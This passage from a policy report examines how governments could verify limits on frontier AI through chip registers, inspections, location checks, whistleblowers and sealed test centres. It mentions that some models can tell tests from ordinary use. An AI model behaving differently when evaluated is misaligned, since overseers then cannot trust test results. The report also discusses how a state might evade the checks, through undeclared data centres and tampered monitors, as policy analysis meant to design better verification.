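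Compute accounting is better at finding a large secret training run than a small project, which could fall within the margin of error. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared jobs account for 6.5 million. The missing 700,000 would be suspicious if the sensors were accurate to within 5%, or 360,000 chip-hours. Even that gap is only about 0.3% of the 246 million chip-hours that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4.

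### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, follow it to a data centre and return to check that it is still there. Cameras and jointly guarded exits would show whether anyone had moved it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted continuous monitoring of this kind at missile factories under the START treaty.

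The main weakness is that companies have already sold millions of chips without any central record. Sales documents and owners' reports could locate many of them, but probably not all. A training run like Grok 4's needs about 1% of the world's stock of chips, so a register that missed only 1% could leave out enough for such a run if a single government held all the missing chips.

Chips could also report their location. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area. Each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in current chips are safe from the most capable intelligence agencies.

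### People who might talk

Frontier models take many people to build. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies listed for three of them: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (without Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers. Any of these people could report a secret project, contradict a colleague in an interview or pass information to a foreign agency.

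In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 methods that could help governments check whether restrictions on AI research are being followed. Eight are aimed at hidden projects, and he thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best. To encourage whistleblowers, he suggests asylum for them and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

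Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

A legal right to inspect may achieve little if governments are reluctant to use it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever made such a demand.

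A state can also limit a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. Even a large staff doesn't guarantee a leak. The Soviet germ weapons organisation Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for about 16 years. Automating research would reduce the number of people who might leak, although someone would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

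### How soon the methods could be ready

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates, except in the first row, where the assessment comes from Baker and colleagues and Scher.

| Method | What it observes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | What staff know | Little preparation |
| Satellite images | Construction of data centres, chip factories and power supplies | Under 1 year |
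| Register of chips | Who owns each chip and where it is | Under 1 year |
| Inspections of data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Under 1 year |
| Jointly guarded exits | Chips entering or leaving a site | Under 2 years |
| Comparing power use with an approved pattern | Whether chips are still doing the approved work | Under 2 years |
| Secure monitoring devices added to existing chips | What the chips are computing | 1–3 years |
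| Timed messages to chips | A chip's rough location | 2–4 years |
| New chips with stronger built-in security | What the chips are computing | 2–5 years |

These estimates date from November 2024 and assume that governments badly want an agreement. The methods will be ready only if people develop them. In June 2026 Scher still thought that monitoring what chips do would need a lot of research and development. Baker and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025 and found hardly anyone working on most of the technical problems they listed. They identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one of the main hardware approaches.

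The hardware might also be expensive. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. If current AI chips proved too insecure for verification, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a government racing to build AGI should develop verification technology at the same time. If the government later found that it couldn't make its system safe and wanted to negotiate, it could offer verification as well as a promise to stop.

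### Why several methods work better than one

Suppose a government uses three independent methods, each with a 50% chance of catching a secret project. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch it 87.5% of the time.

Real methods are not independent, because a project that can evade one can often evade the others. A small, closely watched staff makes whistleblowing, interviews and spying all less effective. Suppose half of all secret projects are well hidden and half are careless, and each method has a 20% chance of finding a well-hidden project and an 80% chance of finding a careless one. On average, each method still catches half of all projects, and the three together catch 74%. But they catch 99% of the careless projects and only 49% of the well-hidden ones, which probably matter most.

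Detection methods can also reinforce each other. Baker and colleagues point out that tampering with monitoring equipment takes engineers, technicians and perhaps people at a chip factory, any of whom might talk. A government that tried to defeat the technical checks would therefore increase its risk of being reported.

Extra detection methods don't help if they all cover the same sites. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding forbidden work in declared data centres but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared one, a government that wanted to cheat would build an undeclared one and face a 30% chance of being caught.

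Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If three independent methods each have a 5% chance of flagging an innocent country, the chance that at least one will do so is 14%. A false alarm could be dangerous if the accuser responded by racing or attacking. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and only later demanding a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips.

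No known study has measured how often any of these methods would catch a real AI project, so the percentages here are only illustrative. But verification could be useful even if it is far from certain to work. In a trust dilemma, even a 50% chance of discovering a project in time can be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

### What leaves few traces

Research needs far less hardware than a frontier training run. According to an analysis by Barnett that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher doesn't know of any way to find every group of chips that small. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, because a government could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research.

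Researchers still have to test their ideas at larger scales, and the extra chips this requires make the work easier to detect. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs in known data centres and look for undeclared methods. A secret laboratory could still make discoveries, but it would have trouble using them at the largest sites.

Fine-tuning and everyday use are harder to police. Monitoring a model's use means tracking every copy, which becomes very difficult once its weights have left a few secure buildings. Inspectors could probably check a limit on large training runs long before they could check a ban on using AI to choose targets. Most of the secret work known so far, such as running commercial models on classified networks, would not break a limit on training.

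Better algorithms will gradually make large projects smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model as good as Grok 4 would need about 16,000 chips after two years and 1,800 after four, down from 145,000. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so each site can be smaller. Inspectors would have to monitor more and more places, including some with no connection to frontier AI.

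Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can permanently prevent a particular AI capability from spreading, but they think verification could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences. Such a delay would be enough for advocates of a slowdown who want a year or two for safety research, though critics of restraint can fairly object that it is not a permanent solution.

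### Checking without exposing military secrets

Coe and Vaynman described a conflict between reassuring a rival and staying safe from attack. That conflict would be most severe at military sites, because a visit to a military data centre could reveal how an army chooses its targets, which weaknesses it has found in foreign networks or where a missile would do the most damage.

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes identified banned weapons by measuring a single property. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, with little disruption to the base.

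No instrument can detect an AI model's capabilities the way a neutron detector can detect nuclear material. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but neither shows what a model can do. Tests are also inconclusive, because a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, and some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Inspectors would have an easier job if an agreement limited something physical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128. Data could move quickly between chips in a group but only slowly to and from the outside world. An army could use the chips to run a text model but not to train a frontier model across many groups. Inspectors would examine the network equipment and install cameras, without seeing any code or questions officers typed. However, the slow connections might rule out generating images or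 video, and an army could still fine-tune a model within one group.

If inspectors need to examine the model itself, they could do so in a sealed computing centre that both sides guard. The owner would bring in the model, the inspectors would run their tests, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would leave the building. Baker and colleagues warn that either side might build hidden functions for spying or sabotage into the equipment. Both governments could approve a common design and take apart random samples, but AI chips are so complicated that checking them would be difficult.

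A simpler answer is to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to do this because putting them there could make verification much harder. The US Army's offer of land on its bases for commercial data centres and the Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal both go against this advice. Officers would have good reasons to object to it, since they can't put classified data in a building that foreign inspectors visit, and a base is easier to defend.

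One compromise would be to train large models only at civilian sites and let armies keep a limited number of chips on their bases. Inspectors could count the chips at the gate without going inside. But they could not see how armies used those chips, and the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved.

Even a list of civilian data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that countries can protect data centres with deterrence and physical shielding. The comparison is imperfect because both countries also had submarines that could survive an attack on those bases, while a country might have most of its AI computing in a few large buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend gathering chips in fewer places to make inspections easier, but this would make each place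 a more valuable target.
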